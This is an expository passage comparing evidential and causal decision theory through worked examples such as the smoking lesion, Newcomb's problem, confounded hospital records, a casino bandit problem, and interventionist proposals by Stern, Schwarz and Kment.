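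That conclusion sounds more absurd than it is because readers know how rain and vaccines work and the imagined agent does not. A follower of CDT who knew only the same frequencies would not know which arrows to draw in her causal graph, so she could do better only by luck.

### The urge to smoke

The smoking lesion is harder for EDT because the lesion may influence the agent's behaviour too. Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5. People smoke with probability 0.8 if they have it and 0.2 if they don't, and they get cancer with probability 0.9 if they have it and 0.1 if they don't. Smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer −100.

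By these numbers, 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have the lesion. The probability of cancer is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for smokers and 0.26 for non-smokers.

V(smoke) = 10 − 74 = −64

V(abstain) = −26

On CDT her probability of cancer is 0.5 either way, so smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. The theories disagree.

According to the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, a lesion would presumably affect a deliberate choice by giving the agent a desire to smoke, and she can notice that desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Suppose 90 percent of people with the lesion and 10 percent of people without it have this desire. Suppose also that, whether or not they have the lesion, people with the desire smoke with probability 0.875 and people without the desire smoke with probability 0.125. These figures produce the original smoking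 rates, since 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8 for people with the lesion and 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2 for people without it.

An agent who notices an urge becomes 90 percent confident that she has the lesion, so her probability of cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Smoking does not raise that probability further, because the urge screens off the act from the lesion, meaning that among people with the urge, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion.

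| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Urge unknown | −64 | −26 |
| Feels the urge | −72 | −82 |
| Feels no urge | −8 | −18 |

Once she knows whether she has the urge, EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by the same margin of 10 as CDT.

The defence depends on good introspection. Suppose she is only 90 percent confident that what she feels is the urge, and her behaviour still depends on whether it is. Smoking would raise her credence in the urge to about 0.98, and abstaining would lower it to about 0.56. Her probability of cancer is 0.81 if she smokes and 0.54 if she abstains, so EDT values smoking at −71 and abstaining at −54. With these numbers, an agent who suspects she has the urge must be more than about 97 percent sure of it for EDT to recommend smoking. CDT recommends smoking however little she knows about her urges, as long as she knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

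An evidentialist can question whether an unnoticed urge would affect someone who chooses by calculating expected utilities. Her choice depends on her credences and utilities, and an urge that changes neither has no obvious way to affect it. A correlation found among people who smoke on impulse may therefore not hold for her. If everyone followed naive EDT and nobody knew whether they had the lesion, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion among them. But real people often act on impulses they don't notice, even after careful calculation.

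*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* reaches the tickle defence's conclusion by looking at the agent's reasons. Someone who abstains because she dislikes tobacco probably lacks the lesion. Someone who likes smoking and abstains only to avoid cancer has no such reason to think she lacks it. The author adds that this reasoning does not apply to Newcomb's problem or to a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself, because the copy will make the same choice for the same reasons, whatever those reasons are.

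### Two conditions for agreement

The hospital and smoking cases are instances of a general result. EDT and CDT give the same advice if two conditions hold:

- The agent's credences fit her causal graph. If the graph implies that two things are independent once a third is known, they are also independent in her credences.
- She evaluates each act given all the inputs to her decision, meaning everything in the graph that directly influences which act she chooses.

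The proof uses the truncated factorisation. Let z be the inputs to the decision, and let v be a complete course of events that includes z and the act a. The do-operator deletes the act's factor, P(a | z), from the agent's credence in v:

P(v | do(a)) = P(v) / P(a | z)

Her act doesn't influence its own causes, so z has the same probability after do(a) as before. Dividing by P(z) gives the probability of v once she also knows z:

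P(v | do(a), z) = P(v) / [P(a | z) · P(z)] = P(v) / P(a and z) = P(v | a, z)

The last expression is the one EDT uses, so the theories assign the same probabilities. The proof requires P(a | z) > 0, so it does not cover acts the agent would never choose given those inputs.

Newcomb's problem violates at least one of the conditions whenever EDT recommends one-boxing. If the agent knew the disposition behind both the forecast and her choice, she would learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. She one-boxes because she does not fully know what her choice depends on.

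The other way the theories can disagree does not involve a hidden physical fact. Suppose two identical calculators in different cities multiply the same two large numbers. Someone who knows exactly how both work, but has not done the multiplication, will expect them to display the same answer. If she sees one display, she learns what the other shows. Neither display influences the other, and she was unsure only about a fact of arithmetic, which a graph of physical causes leaves out. The choices of two copies of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma are correlated in the same way, and EDT uses such correlations while CDT ignores them.

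In cases without predictors or copies, an evidentialist can therefore blame any disagreement with CDT on an input that the agent failed to condition on. But people rarely know all the inputs to their decisions, which may include moods, habits and brain chemistry. CDT has requirements too. Shpitser thinks it is the right theory to use when the agent knows the causal structure, that structure contains no loops and includes everything she cares about, and her act breaks the links from the act's usual causes. He also required that the problem not be "crazy", as problems involving predictors are, but admitted that he didn't know how to state this condition exactly.

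### When nobody recorded the confounder

If the hospital never recorded how ill its patients were, a doctor cannot adjust for severity, whichever decision theory they follow. The records may still be useful, because Shpitser gave a formula that can sometimes recover the effect of a treatment even when the confounder is hidden.

Suppose that the drug affects survival only by lowering the level of virus in the blood, and that severity influences this level only through who gets the drug. Half the patients take it. The virus falls to a low level in 90 percent of treated and 10 percent of untreated patients. The death rates are:

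| | Low virus level | High virus level |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 34% | 52% |
| Untreated | 16% | 28% |

Treated patients again die more often overall, at 0.9 × 34 + 0.1 × 52 = 35.8 percent, compared with 26.8 percent of untreated patients. Shpitser's formula, with *l* for the virus level and *d* for whether a patient took the drug, is:

P(death | do(drug)) = Σₗ P(l | drug) · Σ_d P(death | l, d) · P(d)

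The inner sum gives the death rate at each virus level for the hospital's usual mix of treated and untreated patients. This is (34 + 16) / 2 = 25 percent at a low level and (52 + 28) / 2 = 40 percent at a high one. The outer sum then weights these rates by how often each level occurs with and without the drug:

Treat: 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 40 = 26.5 percent

Withhold: 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 40 = 38.5 percent

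So the drug saves lives, and the doctor can discover this without knowing how ill anyone was. The method works because treated patients with low virus levels are as ill on average as treated patients with high levels, and the same is true of untreated patients.

Everything on the right-hand side of the formula is an ordinary probability, so a follower of EDT can calculate it. She can also justify using it if she cannot tell how ill her patient is. Her prescribing the drug is then no evidence about how ill he is, and his probability of dying if she treats him is 26.5 percent. But she must already know that the drug works only through the virus level, which is a belief about causes that she cannot learn from the death rates.

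### One table, two causal stories

The table of 1,000 patients can also support the opposite advice. Suppose the numbers are the same, but the top row contains patients who suffered liver damage in the weeks after the doctor's decision and the bottom row contains those who did not, instead of the rows grouping patients by how ill they were on arrival. If the drug causes the damage and there is no confounder, treating a patient raises his probability of liver damage from 20 to 80 percent and his probability of death from 20 to 33 percent, so the doctor should withhold the drug. Adjusting for liver damage would be a mistake, because the estimate of the drug's effect would then leave out the main way the drug kills people.

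No calculation that uses only the numbers can distinguish these two stories, just as none could show whether Newcomb's predictor sees the future. Many causal graphs have the same problem. If A influences B and B influences C, then A and C are independent once B is known, but the same is true if the influence runs from C to B to A. A commenter on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* summarizes this as "No causes in—no causes out", meaning that nobody can infer causal relationships from conditional probabilities without some further assumption.

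A doctor who follows EDT can distinguish the two hospitals if she conditions on what she knows when she decides. She can know how ill her patient is before she prescribes the drug, but she can't know whether it will damage his liver. Timing therefore lets her make some of the distinctions that a follower of CDT makes using causal arrows.

A doctor without a chart must still decide which correlations in the records apply to her own patient. She should expect the drug to be as closely correlated with liver damage as before, but not to be correlated with severity. Earlier doctors looked at severity before they prescribed, which explains the correlation with severity but not the one with liver damage. She can use that explanation as evidence even though it is not in the records. The objection that evidential decision theory (EDT) ignores relevant information therefore applies to someone who uses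 only the records, but EDT does not require that.

### Adding the decision as a variable

Evidentialists can try to build this kind of knowledge into the probabilities. Fast sprinters are more likely than slow ones to be wearing gold medals, but putting on a medal makes nobody faster. A critic in the comments on *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* argues that EDT has no formal way to express this difference. A defender replies that one can add another variable, the decision to put on a medal, and still use only ordinary conditional probabilities. Someone who is wearing a medal because she decided to put one on is no more likely than anyone else to be fast, while someone who is wearing one for another reason probably is fast.

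The same step handles the smoking lesion problem if a decision to smoke, made to maximise expected utility, is uncorrelated with the lesion. The defender concedes that this step does not give EDT a full account of causation, because it doesn't distinguish a common cause from a causal chain.

The critic answers with the example of a doctor who prescribes according to a patient's vital signs. To find the effect of the medicine, one needs to know what would happen if the doctor decided arbitrarily, without regard to those signs. One can add a variable for an arbitrary decision, but it must obey certain rules. For example, if the arbitrary decisions happened to give the medicine to exactly the patients who got it anyway, those patients' outcomes would have to be the same as before. The critic argues that anyone who writes down sensible rules of this kind ends up with the standard mathematics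 of interventions, and that the new variable is then the same as do(a).

This may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't settle which theory to follow. Whether a person's decision is arbitrary in this sense depends on the person. If an urge she hasn't noticed influences her decision to smoke, then the decision is also correlated with the lesion, and a follower of EDT will take that correlation into account while a follower of CDT will ignore it. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour trace the dispute between the theories to whether the agent regards her choice as an intervention.

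### Systems best left alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that conditioning on confounders cannot reproduce everything CDT can do. His example is a computer that occasionally freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone because that won't change how likely it is to work, whereas any attempt to repair it will probably make it worse.

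He models the problem as a system with two parts, each with two possible states. The system works when the states match, and the second part normally adjusts itself to the first. Suppose, for example, that the first part is equally likely to be in either state and the second matches it 90 percent of the time, so the system works with probability 0.9. If the owner forces the second part into one state, it no longer responds to the first, and the probability that they match falls to 0.5. On CDT, doing nothing leaves the causal graph unchanged, so its value is 0.9, while forcing the second part into either state has a value of 0.5.

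The state of the first part is a confounder because it influences both the second part and whether the system works. Adjusting for it gives the correct value of 0.5 for forcing the second part into a state. But leaving the system alone is not a state of the second part, so the adjustment gives no value for that option.

Vassend then tries to state the owner's two reasons as an evidentialist would:

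P(works | leave alone) = P(works)

P(works | interfere) < P(works)

These cannot both be true if there is any chance that she will interfere. P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each act. If she is 10 percent likely to interfere, P(works) is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Leaving the system alone then raises the probability that it works from 0.86 to 0.9, even though she does nothing to it.

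Some philosophers deny that agents have credences about their own acts. Vassend replies that an agent's other credences must at least be compatible with having such credences. For example, a student would be irrational if she gave herself a 20 percent chance of passing if she studied, a 20 percent chance if she didn't, and a 90 percent chance overall. This reply leaves a gap in his proof. If the owner is certain to leave the system alone, P(works) is 0.9 and both statements are true. The contradiction arises only if interfering has a positive probability, although that is a reasonable assumption about someone who is still deciding.

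EDT recommends the right act here, since 0.9 is higher than 0.5, but Vassend objects to its reasoning. People often lack precise probabilities and decide based on general claims such as the owner's two reasons, and he thinks a complete theory should be able to represent this. He also objects that a follower of EDT can't take her probabilities from experience in the natural way. If the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, the owner would like to say it has a two-thirds chance of getting through next week without freezing. But on EDT, that chance depends partly on how likely she is to meddle with it.

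An evidentialist can answer this objection fairly well. The owner left the computer alone throughout those weeks, so its record is evidence about P(works | leave alone). She doesn't need to know P(works) to set that probability to two-thirds, judge that any repair she attempted would do worse, and conclude that she should leave it alone. And anyone who has credences about her own acts must let them affect her credences about what those acts influence, whichever decision theory she follows.

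One can also put the owner's act into the graph as a variable with three values, one for leaving the system alone and one for each way of interfering. If the conditional probabilities given each value match CDT's, EDT ranks the acts correctly. Vassend objects that the owner has then used two probability functions, one for the undisturbed system and one for the system with her in it, and that only a causal belief explains how they are related. He warns that the dispute disappears if evidentialists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, because they could then stipulate that P(cancer | smoking) equals P(cancer | do(smoking)) without mentioning urges.

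The claim that EDT and CDT differ only in a probability term may describe just a difference in notation unless evidentialists say which conditional probabilities are legitimate.

### When CDT discards evidence

A follower of CDT can also overlook something she knows. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. The casino has found that a gambler's choice of machine depends on whether she is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, though the gamblers don't know this. The machines detect both conditions and pay less on whichever machine she is naturally inclined to play. All four combinations are equally likely:

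| Gambler and lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 percent of the time on either machine, so P(win | machine) is 0.15 for both. To check that the machines meet the legal minimum of 30 percent, inspectors assign gamblers to them at random. These gamblers win 30 percent of the time on each machine, so P(win | do(machine)) is 0.30 for both. Neither probability is a reason to prefer one machine. But a gambler who notices which machine attracts her and plays the other one wins 45 percent of the time.

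She can work out the 45 percent without knowing how the machines operate. Half the people whom the inspectors send to machine 2 were inclined to play it anyway, and they win 15 percent of the time. The other half were inclined to play machine 1. If this second half wins with probability x, and the two halves together win 30 percent of the time, then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x = 0.30, so x is 0.45.

In a second version of the example, gamblers who choose for themselves win 40 percent of the time on machine 1 and 15 percent on machine 2. In a randomised trial, machine 2 wins slightly more often, 37.5 percent of the time compared with 35 percent for machine 1. The best policy is again to play the machine one is not inclined to play, which wins 45 percent of the time on average. Someone who relied on the trial alone would always play machine 2.

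Bareinboim and colleagues tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which option pays best. In the first version of the casino, it did no better than choosing at random, winning about 150 fewer times per 1,000 plays than the best possible policy. When they also gave it the gambler's inclination, the gap fell to about 11. When they added the records of how gamblers do when they follow their inclinations, it fell to about 1.

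The algorithm that did badly used P(win | do(machine)), which averages over gamblers with different inclinations. Bareinboim and colleagues propose that a gambler instead compare what she would win on each machine given her inclination. CDT can accept this, because Lewis's formula uses the agent's current credences, which should reflect her inclination. The example is therefore an objection to naive CDT, just as HAART is an objection to naive EDT. In each case, someone uses an average for a whole population when she knows something more specific about herself or her patient.

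Like the urge to smoke, the inclination is evidence about a hidden condition, and the agent can have it without acting on it. A follower of EDT should condition on it too, but the casino's ordinary records contain nobody who felt drawn to one machine and played the other. She needs the randomised trial to find out how such people do. Once she has its results, both theories recommend switching, which gives her a 45 percent chance of winning.

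### Causal beliefs as evidence

In all these examples, a sensible follower of EDT uses beliefs about causes, such as why earlier doctors prescribed a drug or how a lesion could affect a choice. She can treat these beliefs like any other evidence when she estimates P(O | A) and still be following EDT, although critics say that this makes her a follower of CDT. CDT gives causation a further role by requiring an agent to ignore any correlation that remains after she has taken all her evidence into account, unless her act produces it.

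Ahmed denies that causation needs this further role. He uses "causalism" for the view that a rational choice must take account of whether an act is causally relevant to what the agent wants. He thinks only the strength with which the act indicates a good outcome matters. In realistic cases with a common cause, such as the smoking lesion, he argues that the cause works through the agent's desires and beliefs, so EDT and CDT recommend the same act once she takes these into account. Where the theories do disagree, he argues that CDT's recommendation is no better and sometimes worse. Since EDT doesn't need a separate notion of causal relevance, he thinks it is the simpler theory and that causalists have to show what the extra notion is for.

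The weakest part of this argument is the claim about common causes. It requires agents to know their own motives well, and in the example above, 90 percent confidence was not enough. An evidentialist could still say that an agent who doesn't know her motives should treat her act as evidence about them. She would then not smoke in the unclear cases, which most causalists would consider a mistake.

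Ahmed also describes a case in which an act helps cause a good outcome without being evidence for it. A medieval soldier can spend his last thirty florins on armour or on drink. A predictor has told him that he will be dead by the end of tomorrow's battle, and such predictions are right 99 percent of the time whether or not the soldier wears armour. Armour still stops arrows, but he has a one percent chance of surviving either way, so EDT recommends the drink.

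Ahmed suggests that CDT may give no recommendation in this case. Its advice depends on whether armour would have saved the soldiers who died without it, and the soldier can't tell this from the predictor's record. If he expects to go without armour and thinks it would save him, CDT favours buying it, even though he knows that soldiers with armour have died just as often after such a prediction.

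## Deciding whether choosing an act is an intervention

In the smoking lesion, both sides accept the same causal graph and still choose differently. This may not refute the factual reading of the claim, because they could disagree about a question the graph leaves open. The graph shows how smoking usually comes about, but not how a person's own decision to smoke fits in. Her smoking is evidence that she has the lesion if the lesion works through her decision, but not if her decision frees the act from its usual causes.

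Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate depends on whether choosing an act is an intervention. In their view, both camps can use ordinary conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey's formula does, and differ only over what to condition on. One can condition on an event, such as smoking, or on an action that brings the event about. Conditioning on the action gives CDT's advice if the action is an intervention.

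### Adding an intervention to the graph

Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, draws the smoking case with one extra variable:

Intervention → Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

The intervention is an outside cause of smoking. Suppose it has three settings: "smoke", "abstain" and "off". When it is off, smoking depends on the lesion as usual. The other two settings fix whether the agent smokes, regardless of the lesion.

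Under the causal Markov condition, a standard rule for such graphs, two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or someone already has evidence about a common effect of both. Smoking is a common effect of the intervention and the lesion, but an agent who is still deciding does not know whether she will smoke. Intervening therefore gives her no evidence about the lesion or about cancer.

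The earlier numbers for the smoking lesion show the effect. The agent is 50 percent confident that she has the lesion, and she values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100.

| What she conditions on | Probability of the lesion | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.8 | 0.74 | −64 |
| Abstaining | 0.2 | 0.26 | −26 |
| Intervening to smoke | 0.5 | 0.5 | −40 |
| Intervening to abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 |

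Every row uses Jeffrey's formula. The first two rows give EDT's usual values and the last two give CDT's. CDT's values can also be computed with the do-operator, which deletes a factor from the agent's probabilities, but here she keeps all her probabilities and conditions on a different event.

The graphs also help to find new cases in which the theories disagree. Stern imagines a planet where either of two genes can make people short. One gene also disposes them to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short, finds smoking unpleasant and would hate to have cancer. If he doesn't smoke, he probably lacks the smoking gene, so the cancer gene is more likely to be the reason he is short. EDT therefore gives him a reason to smoke. Intervening would give him no evidence about either gene, so he has no reason to smoke if he conditions on intervening.

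### Evidence about the future

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) concludes from Glymour and Meek's analysis that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. He extends their analysis to "exotic" problems, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. According to Stern, Hitchcock also argues more broadly that anyone facing a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit her assumptions about its causal structure and the question she is asking. Two people who disagree about a problem can then check whether they have assumed different causal structures before they conclude that they follow different norms.

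One of Stern's own exotic cases has the structure of a crystal-ball problem. This time smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has told the agent that her lungs will blacken. The graph is a chain:

Intervention → Smoking → Black lungs → Cancer

Since she already knows about her lungs, she learns nothing more about cancer from smoking, and conditioning on the intervention favours smoking if she would enjoy it. Stern notes that Lewis's version of CDT also supports smoking, while Sobel's gives her a reason to abstain, because smoking would raise the chance of cancer.

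Knowledge of an effect can also create the kind of correlation that interventions are supposed to remove. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies of smokers survive more often than other underweight babies, because smoking is a less dangerous cause of low weight than a certain genetic condition. Suppose that one baby in five has the condition, and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. If the woman intervenes to smoke, the probability that her baby has the condition is 0.2. If she intervenes not to smoke, it is 1, because nothing else could explain the low weight. Smoking has no effect on whether the baby has the condition, but Jeffrey's formula counts the lower probability in favour of smoking even when she conditions on an intervention.

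The Markov condition permits this correlation because she has evidence about low weight, which is a common effect. Treating every choice as an intervention is therefore not enough to turn EDT into CDT in exotic cases. To fix this, Stern proposes a new way of updating on evidence about the future, which he thinks makes sense only with a different conception of choice.

### Whether an intervention is available

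In ordinary English, anyone who makes a free choice can be said to intervene. In the technical sense, the act must also have a cause independent of its other causes in the graph. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that an agent may have no such cause available. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor errs only because it sees imperfect signs of the agent's disposition, and that this disposition fully determines what she does. Then nothing outside the disposition could make her one-box. A robot that runs a fixed program is in the same position, yet it still has to select an act, and many people study decision theory in order to design such machines.

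Schwarz also describes outside causes of the wrong kind, such as random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles that might occasionally make her take one box whatever her disposition. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they break the link between disposition and act. But if she conditioned on one, she would learn how good it would be to have a lucky twitch, which she cannot control and which does not respond to her beliefs or desires.

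The source of the predictor's errors in Newcomb's problem makes no difference when one applies the do-operator, but it should greatly affect an agent's confidence that she is intervening. In one of Stern's examples, the predictor is right 95 percent of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent should then be sure that she is not intervening. In another, ten people out of a hundred have free will that no prior cause influences, and none of them knows it. The predictor is right about half of these ten and all of the other ninety, so its overall accuracy is again 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Here each person should be 10 percent confident that she is intervening.

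A defender of two-boxing can respond by being stricter about what counts as a choice. As Stern reconstructs this reply, an agent in Newcomb's problem has no reason to think she is an exception to the predictor's record, so she should be confident that she is not intervening. But a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the problem, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She should therefore set aside the possibility that she isn't intervening and choose on the assumption that she is.

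This reply still advises taking both boxes, but it gives up the claim that two-boxers and one-boxers hold different beliefs about what is happening. Both can now agree that the agent is probably not intervening. The two-boxer adds a rule about how to choose, which is that the agent should ignore this probability.

### When the chances are uncertain

Another gap appears even if the agent is certain that she is intervening. The Markov condition is plausible as a constraint on objective chances, but a reasonable person's credences can violate it if she doesn't know the chances. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (British Society for the Philosophy of Science) uses the example of someone who looks out of a window in New Orleans. What she sees can be evidence about the chance of bad air in Shanghai, and so about the air itself, although neither city's air affects the other's.

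Schwarz works out how this affects a decision. Suppose the agent is sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that her choice is an intervention. She is undecided between two hypotheses about the chances. On H₁, intervening to smoke and getting cancer each have a chance of 0.9, and on H₂ each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent on both hypotheses.

Her credence in cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But if she intervenes to smoke, H₁ becomes more likely:

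P(H₁ | intervene to smoke) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

P(cancer | intervene to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The corresponding probability for abstaining is 0.18. With the utilities used above, intervening to smoke is worth 10 − 82 = −72 and intervening to abstain is worth −18. Under Glymour and Meek's proposal, she should therefore abstain, even though she has no doubts about the causal structure or her power to intervene.

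Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this result by returning to Lewis's formula. Each K is now a causal graph together with the chances that go with it:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(do(A) and K)

Smoking is worth 10 − 90 = −80 on H₁ and 10 − 10 = 0 on H₂, for an average of −40. Abstaining is worth −90 on H₁ and −10 on H₂, for an average of −50. The formula recommends smoking because it weights the two hypotheses by the agent's unconditional credences, which her act cannot change.

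Schwarz first thought that this repair made interventions redundant. If each K already specifies whether the opaque box contains the million, Lewis's formula recommends two-boxing when applied to ordinary acts, so the agent need not ask whether she can intervene. He became less confident after talking to Stern. In *IDT again*, he explains that causal models normally contain no arrow that could be deleted without loss. If a hypothesis makes it certain that the box is full, the arrow from the forecast to the box seems unnecessary. But if the hypothesis states only how reliable the predictor is, Newcomb's problem has a single K, and one-boxing is still good news within it. He then found it hard to see how Stern's theory could recommend two-boxing, since the agent should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever she decides.

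Stern has also tried to rescue the original proposal by restricting the chances of choices. On the view he explores, a choice is genuine only if each option has the same chance just before the agent decides. In the example above, intervening to smoke would then have a chance of 0.5 on both hypotheses, so learning that she intervenes to smoke would leave the agent's credence in each hypothesis, and in cancer, at 0.5. He argues that constraints on the chances of choices can also deal with evidence about the future, although he doesn't claim to have shown that people's choices meet them.

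People often come to a decision with inclinations from their upbringing, genes or personality. If a choice is genuine only when such things leave the chances even, many ordinary decisions are not genuine choices. Nobody could predict a choice with even chances from its past 99 percent of the time, so this conception also implies that nobody ever faces Newcomb's problem as described.

### Mixing the two calculations

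Glymour and Meek advise an agent to work out whether she is intervening and then proceed accordingly. Stern objects that the agent may remain unsure whether she is intervening, and that there is more than one way to fail to intervene.

The simplest way to handle uncertainty is to average the two calculations. Let *q* be the agent's credence that she is intervening, and suppose that it is the same whichever act she chooses. Let *m* be the probability of the million if she intervenes. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time about everyone else, the averages are:

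One-boxing: *q* × 1,000,000*m* + (1 − *q*) × 990,000

Two-boxing: *q* × (1,000,000*m* + 1,000) + (1 − *q*) × 11,000

When she subtracts the second line from the first, *m* cancels out and the advantage of one-boxing is:

979,000(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*

This is positive when 1 − *q* is above 1/980, or about 0.001, so an agent who is 99.8 percent sure she is intervening should still take one box. If she is only 50 percent sure, and *m* is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $745,000 and two-boxing $256,000.

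The threshold depends on the stakes and the predictor's accuracy. For a predictor with accuracy *p*, one-boxing is better when 1 − *q* is above 0.001 / (2*p* − 1), which is 0.005 for a predictor who is right 60 percent of the time. In the smoking lesion case, smoking is better by 10 if the agent intervenes and worse by 38 if she doesn't, so she should smoke only if she is more than about 79 percent sure that she is intervening.

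A follower of EDT can accept the average without giving up any of her theory, even though it looks like a compromise between EDT and CDT. V(A) is the same whichever partition she uses, so she can divide the possibilities into those in which she intervenes and those in which she doesn't, and this gives exactly the average above. A follower of CDT who uses Lewis's formula takes both boxes at every value of *q*.

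The assumption that *q* is the same for both acts is important, and it fails for the agent described earlier who is sure to two-box unless she makes a random slip after the forecast. For her, one-boxing would always be an intervention and two-boxing never would be, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

### Different ways of failing to intervene

Stern rejects the average as a general rule because it treats all failures to intervene alike. In his example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and tiredness. A weird obsession with Halloween also leads children to have yellowish skin, and gets them ostracised at school. Moriah knows that iron has nothing to do with her intention to colour her skin, but she might have the obsession, and it might be influencing her.

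Suppose that 10 percent of people suffer from fatigue, compared with 50 percent of people with yellowish skin, and that Moriah is 60 percent sure that she is intervening. If she colours her skin, the average gives her probability of fatigue as 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. The probability should be 0.1, because the only influence she suspects is the obsession, and the obsession doesn't cause fatigue. The 0.5 is the rate among everyone with yellowish skin, including people whose skin is yellowish because they lack iron.

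His replacement, which Stern calls generalized interventionist decision theory, evaluates the intention to act and leaves open where the intention comes from:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(intending A and K)

Some of the causal hypotheses now have an arrow from the obsession to Moriah's intention, and others have no arrow into her intention. None has an arrow from iron deficiency to her intention. Her intention can therefore be evidence that she will be ostracised, but not that she will be tired.

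This theory agrees with EDT when the agent is sure she cannot intervene, as she is when facing an infallible predictor. It also recommends not pressing Egan's button if she is sure that only a psychopath would press it. But in the smoking lesion case it can recommend not smoking, since an agent should seldom be certain that her genes don't influence her intentions. Most philosophers on both sides think smoking is rational in that case, and defenders of EDT often use the tickle defence to reach that verdict.

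Stern accepts the conflict and offers a psychological explanation. People may assume by default that they are intervening. In Egan's case, they still have to ask how likely they are to be psychopaths, which draws their attention to what their decision reveals about them. In the smoking case, smoking is better for an intervening agent whether or not she will get cancer, so nothing prompts her to question the assumption. This explanation is possible, but it does not show that the intuition about smoking is mistaken.

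### When the past determines the act

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment also combines the two theories, but his weights depend instead on whether what the agent will do is determined by the facts that her decision doesn't affect.

He starts from a bet devised by Ahmed. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything, and that she can't influence either. She can raise her arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

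| | The past and the laws require her to keep it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Under CDT, she gives the left-hand column the same probability whichever act she considers. Raising her arm is $9 better in each column, so she should raise it. But if she raises it, she will know that the past did not require her to keep it down, and she will lose $1. If she keeps it down, she will win $1. EDT therefore favours keeping it down, and Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is the only rational choice.

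Kment proposes that an agent evaluate an act by considering the possible worlds in which she does it and the facts unaffected by her decision are as they actually are. She should also assume that the act is compatible with those facts. If the facts determine what she does, only her actual act is compatible with them, so the assumption amounts to supposing that she really does the act, which is conditioning and gives EDT's values. If the facts leave both acts open, the assumption adds no information and she should use CDT. When she is unsure whether the facts determine her act, she should take a weighted average of the EDT and CDT values, with weights that depend on how confident she is that they do.

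If the weights are the same for both acts in Newcomb's problem, the arithmetic is the same as in the simple average above, and a weight of about 0.1 percent on EDT's values favours one-boxing. Kment agrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others, so he has to restrict the principle of dominance.

Kment's question and Stern's can have different answers. Suppose that a lesion raises the chance that an agent will form the intention to smoke, but nothing determines whether she does. On Kment's view she should use CDT, because her act is still open. On Stern's view she should take the correlation into account, because the lesion influences her intention. They also disagree about a predictor that errs 5 percent of the time purely by chance. Stern thinks the predictor's record applies to the agent whatever she chooses, so she should take one box. Under Kment's rule, she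 should follow CDT and take both.

On Kment's view, an agent should follow EDT if the past completely determines her choice, but CDT if the past makes that choice only 99.9 percent likely. The evidence her act provides is almost as strong in the second case, so it is hard to see why so much should depend on strict determination.

### Credences about one's own acts

Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent must regard her act as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, then while she is deliberating, one-boxing is no evidence that the opaque box contains the million, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT and CDT would then agree about Newcomb's problem without any change in EDT's formula.

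Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* recounts the best argument for this requirement that Ahmed could find. According to the argument, while a person is deliberating, asking what she will do is equivalent to asking what she should do. For example, a gambling addict may know that he has often given in to temptation, but his record gives him no reason to gamble tonight. The record is therefore irrelevant to what he should do and, if the two questions are equivalent, also to what he will do.

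Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. The addict's record can support the prediction, but it should not affect his intention, because it gives him no reason to gamble. The argument works only if one treats the prediction as an intention. Schwarz isn't sure about the distinction but agrees that the argument fails. Someone who doubts his own rationality can expect to do one thing while believing he should do another. Schwarz adds that Newcomb's problem needs only a hypothesis about the past. An agent can accept that she will probably one-box if the predictor forecast it, without treating the forecast as a reason to one-box.

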